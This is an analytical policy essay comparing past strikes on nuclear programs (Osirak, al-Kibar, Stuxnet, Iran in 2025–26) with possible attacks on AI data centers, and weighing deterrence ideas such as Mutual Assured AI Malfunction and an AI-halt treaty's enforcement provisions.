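In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct Iraq's nuclear program. She found that the raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it to take a slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The secret program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. In the Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain experience, in case it later acquired a bigger reactor that inspectors couldn't see.

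Her account is the most convincing because it relies on Iraqi evidence about Iraqi intentions. But it can't show what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and he might have started a secret program later anyway.

Iraq's hidden program was also much harder to bomb. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, and they did far more than the bombing to end the program.

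### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. American officials thought it was nearly ready to run. Syria bulldozed the ruins, denied that the building had been a reactor, and did not retaliate. It has not built another reactor in the nineteen years since, which makes the strike the most lasting success on record, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

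Syria depended on a foreign supplier and could not easily start again by itself. Israel also did not officially admit the attack until 2018, so President Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened and avoid a war he would have lost. An attacker would lose that advantage under the MIRI draft, which requires a public statement that would make it more humiliating for the target to back down.

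### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise estimates 11%. American officials privately estimated that the attack delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more skeptical, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010.

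Stuxnet killed nobody and started no war, which is a strong argument for sabotage. But Iran learned from it and built up its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iran for the 2012 attack that erased data on about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 the United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at a site near Isfahan, adding to the damage from Israel's attacks. Estimates of the delay varied widely:

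- A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months.
- The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding an industry.

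Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then accepted a ceasefire. It also shut out IAEA inspectors, and by mid-November 2026 it had still not let them return to any of the sites bombed in that campaign, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

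The war that began in February 2026 did far more damage. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026) reports that Dan Caine, the top American general, said after an April ceasefire that the campaign had hit nearly 80% of Iran's nuclear industrial base. Fighting resumed in July. By then Iran was quickly repairing roads and missile bases, and an Israeli official thought it could rebuild almost everything.

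Repairs to the nuclear program were patchier. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* describes July satellite images showing work at Parchin and at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

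Iran may also still have its most highly enriched uranium. Before June 2025 it held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Specialists told Ynet's Hebrew edition that Iran could build one in less than a year. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the strikes delayed the program significantly but left Iran with the means to rebuild it.

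It is too early to judge the result of the attacks on Iran's nuclear program. The attacks have clearly delayed the program, and as far as outsiders know, Iran has not built a bomb. But the attackers now know less about the program than inspectors did before June 2025, and they may have to keep bombing to maintain the delay.

### What comparisons across cases show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested what made an attack more likely. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred them less than earlier writers had assumed.

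The two also examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 slowed the target's progress toward a bomb, separating peacetime attacks from wartime raids. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime raids did worse, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before any threat was imminent, when the legal case for them was weakest.

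Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding is expensive and suppliers become wary. One that has mastered every step can recover quickly, and an attack may persuade a divided government that it needs a bomb. States between these extremes could either give up or rebuild.

These findings rest on few cases. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three clear examples of limited attacks on nuclear facilities before 2011, one of them in wartime Norway. Attackers also choose targets they expect to destroy, so the record probably makes force look more effective than it would be against a typical program. Still, her pattern fits AI fairly well. A country that imports all its chips resembles Syria in 2007, while China, which can make many of its own, is more like Iran.

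### How a data center differs from an enrichment plant

| | Enrichment plant | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 100 kilowatts to enrich uranium for one bomb a year | About 140 megawatts for 100,000 H100s |
| Shelter | Can fit inside a mountain, as at Fordow | Usually above ground |
| Replacement | Iran makes its own centrifuges | Most countries must import the chips |
| What can survive elsewhere | Enriched uranium, which people can move but not copy | Model weights, which people can copy |
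| Other users | Few or none | Often banks, hospitals and shops |
| Owner | Usually the state | Often a company, sometimes a foreign one |

A data center big enough for a frontier training run is much easier to find than an enrichment plant, because it uses over a thousand times as much electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. It is also easier to disable, because an attacker could destroy just its transformers or cooling equipment, and large transformers can take years to replace. Attackers lose this advantage against small clusters. A thousand H100s, which could exceed the MIRI draft's training ceiling in 12 days, need only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse or a tunnel.

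A working embargo would make the damage from a strike on a data center last longer, because the country could not buy new chips to replace the ones it lost. That is the best reason to think such a strike might resemble the Syrian case.

An attacker's biggest problem is that files are easy to copy. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single small drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A full backup of an unfinished training run is perhaps ten times larger, but the drives holding it would still fit in a bag.

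Suppose a country is using 100,000 H100s for a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, which takes 58 days. On day 50, an attack destroys 90% of the chips. If the developers kept a backup in another city, the remaining 10,000 chips could finish the run in about 80 days. Without a backup, they would have to start again and would need 19 months. The attack would therefore delay the run by ten weeks or a year and a half, depending on whether there was a backup, which would fit on a few drives that satellites cannot see. Destroying the building after the run had ended would not destroy the model.

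Attacking a data center is also politically riskier when a company from another country owns the chips. If an American company owned the chips in a Gulf data center, a Chinese missile strike on it would destroy American property and perhaps kill American engineers.

### The attacks on Amazon in March 2026

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers at the start of the 2026 war gave the first real evidence of how an attack affects such buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

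Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The drones put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service. Besides banking and food delivery, *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists payments, ride sharing and business software among the services that failed. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage," according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

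The military effect is unclear. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, but according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, they did not disclose whether the attacks affected their operations. Drones can evidently disable a modern data center, which harms civilians immediately. The attacks are much weaker evidence that bombing would stop an AI project, because a developer with a backup could continue at another site.

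### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A treaty's members might never need to attack if the threat were enough. The best-known theory of such threats comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to use nuclear weapons because the other could always strike back. The argument has four steps:

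1. A country that alone had ASI could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would regard both outcomes as threats to their survival.
3. They could stop the project in time, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.
4. Knowing this, no country would try to get ASI alone.

Under the theory, rivals would begin by spying and then secretly interfere with training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the data center's computers, cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

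They also doubt that a country could escape attack by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center. The cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to harden them against attack.

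MAIM concerns rival great powers, whereas Article XII of the MIRI draft would mostly have a coalition threaten a weaker state outside the treaty. But both depend on the threat of attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would collapse without it.

### Can rivals see enough to know when to attack?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge one another's progress. They can count chips and buildings, but a better algorithm may matter more, and satellites cannot see it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too fast to detect in time and may be spread across many laboratories. Spying could make matters worse, because agents who watch a rival can also steal its methods.

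Arnold describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI finds this circular. A government that needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat cannot use that threat to get them, unless it also threatens things it can already see.

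A state outside a halt treaty presents the same difficulty. Article XII applies to training above a set number of operations, but without inspectors, treaty members can't easily tell from satellite images whether 100,000 chips are training a new model or running an old one.

### Where is the red line?

Deterrence usually needs a red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A country could take many small steps toward ASI, none of which would seem worth a war.

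Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect such research to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague lines can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

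Abecassis thinks automated research is about the latest place to draw the line. He would draw it much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, because other countries can observe both. The MIRI draft, published later that year, largely follows this approach. An early line is easier to monitor and leaves room for error, but it requires members to threaten war over something that may be years from being dangerous, which makes the threat harder to believe.

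### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that a country has little reason to stop its program under threat of sabotage, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if a rival sabotaged the program. Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably only slow a project down, since developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier backup. In war games he took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, yet both kept advancing.

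Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A country that races anyway has to spend heavily on protecting itself, and other countries can treat its refusal to negotiate as a warning. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a treaty to halt AI development works only if states outside it stop too.

A treaty can better address the RAND argument because it can reward a country that complies. A country that stops can keep its ordinary computing and buy supervised chips, while one that continues risks losing everything in the building. This difference could make the threat effective, provided that members keep their promises.

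### Would threats make war more likely?

A government under attack could respond with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project was too risky. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became secure against hackers, rivals would have only missiles to threaten with, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

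*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison for a race to ASI. Let *V* be what a country gains by winning, *I* the cost of striking first, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. Striking first is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*. If *π* is 10%, the gain must be more than nine times the damage from retaliation, so both sides have good reason to wait. In a race to ASI, the loser may have no way to retaliate afterwards, so waiting is no longer safe.

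In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds to the RAND criticism by doubting that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack, and that they make their AI industries harder to destroy by dispersing, hiding and protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. This advice may suit two rivals that both intend to keep developing AI, but it would undermine a halt treaty, because states outside the treaty could protect a forbidden project in the same ways.

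Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the tension comes from building ASI, and that a hidden, fortified race would frighten governments more. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tries to quantify the disagreement, with China as the country making the threat. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would work. The figures are his own guesses, but they show that a theory can be more likely to fail than to work even when every step is plausible.

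### A small state without nuclear weapons

Treaty members could credibly threaten a small state that had no nuclear weapons or powerful allies. If the state kept its chips at one or two large sites and had to import replacements, a strike could set its AI program back for years, as happened to Syria's nuclear program.

Members' willingness to attack is less certain. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments attack states they already fear. A threat against a hostile dictatorship would be easy to believe, but hardly anyone would expect the United States to bomb Brazil over a commercial training run. Members would do better to threaten friendly outsiders with the loss of their chip supply. The larger danger with weak states may be that attacking them is too easy, since a mistake would do the attacker so little harm.

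### A nuclear-armed state

A threat to attack a state's program is much harder to believe if that state has nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 but attacked neither, although China had no bomb when the United States first considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that retaliation rarely deters attackers, but they mainly studied programs that had not yet produced a usable arsenal, so their finding is little help in judging threats against nuclear-armed states.

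Some nuclear-armed states have suffered limited attacks without responding with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers the next month. These cases support Yudkowsky's view that North Korea might not use nuclear weapons over a strike on a single data center. But a 2022 North Korean law allows a nuclear response to an attack on important strategic targets, and the country's leaders might mistake the first missile for the start of an invasion.

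Whether members would accept that risk depends on how dangerous they think ASI is. Suppose a strike would halve the danger from a project but had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear attack that killed 20 million people, or 2 million expected deaths. If the project carried a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction, the strike would prevent about 40 million expected deaths. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, it would prevent only 800,000, and the strike would do more harm than good. (The figures are only for illustration.)

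The outsider therefore has to believe that members are afraid. Shutting down their own most advanced projects would show this far more convincingly than a speech. Even so, a threat to bomb Russia, or a founding power that had left the treaty, would not be believable except perhaps in the last days before a catastrophe. Members could more credibly threaten covert sabotage and a chip embargo, but these would only delay the outsider.

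### A state under a nuclear ally's protection

If a state outside the treaty relies on a member for protection, members may not need to threaten force. South Korea depends on the United States for its defense, and the United States has already used that dependence to stop a South Korean nuclear project. A US warning that it might withdraw its protection would be easier to believe than a warning that it might bomb Seoul.

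China could not safely make the second threat. A Chinese strike on a data center in South Korea would be an attack on an American ally, even if the treaty allowed it, and could destroy the partnership that the MIRI draft relies on. Members should therefore agree in advance that a protector deals with its own allies first. But a protector may be lenient, as both powers were with their partners in the nuclear trade.

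If a state outside the treaty has a protector that is also outside it, a threat to attack that state is only somewhat more believable than a threat to attack the protector. Belarus has Russian nuclear weapons on its territory, and members could not be sure that Russia would stay out of a fight over a data center in Minsk. Saudi Arabia, which is buying large numbers of AI chips, signed a defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025. Neither government has said clearly whether the pact covers nuclear weapons, and that doubt alone might make members hesitate.
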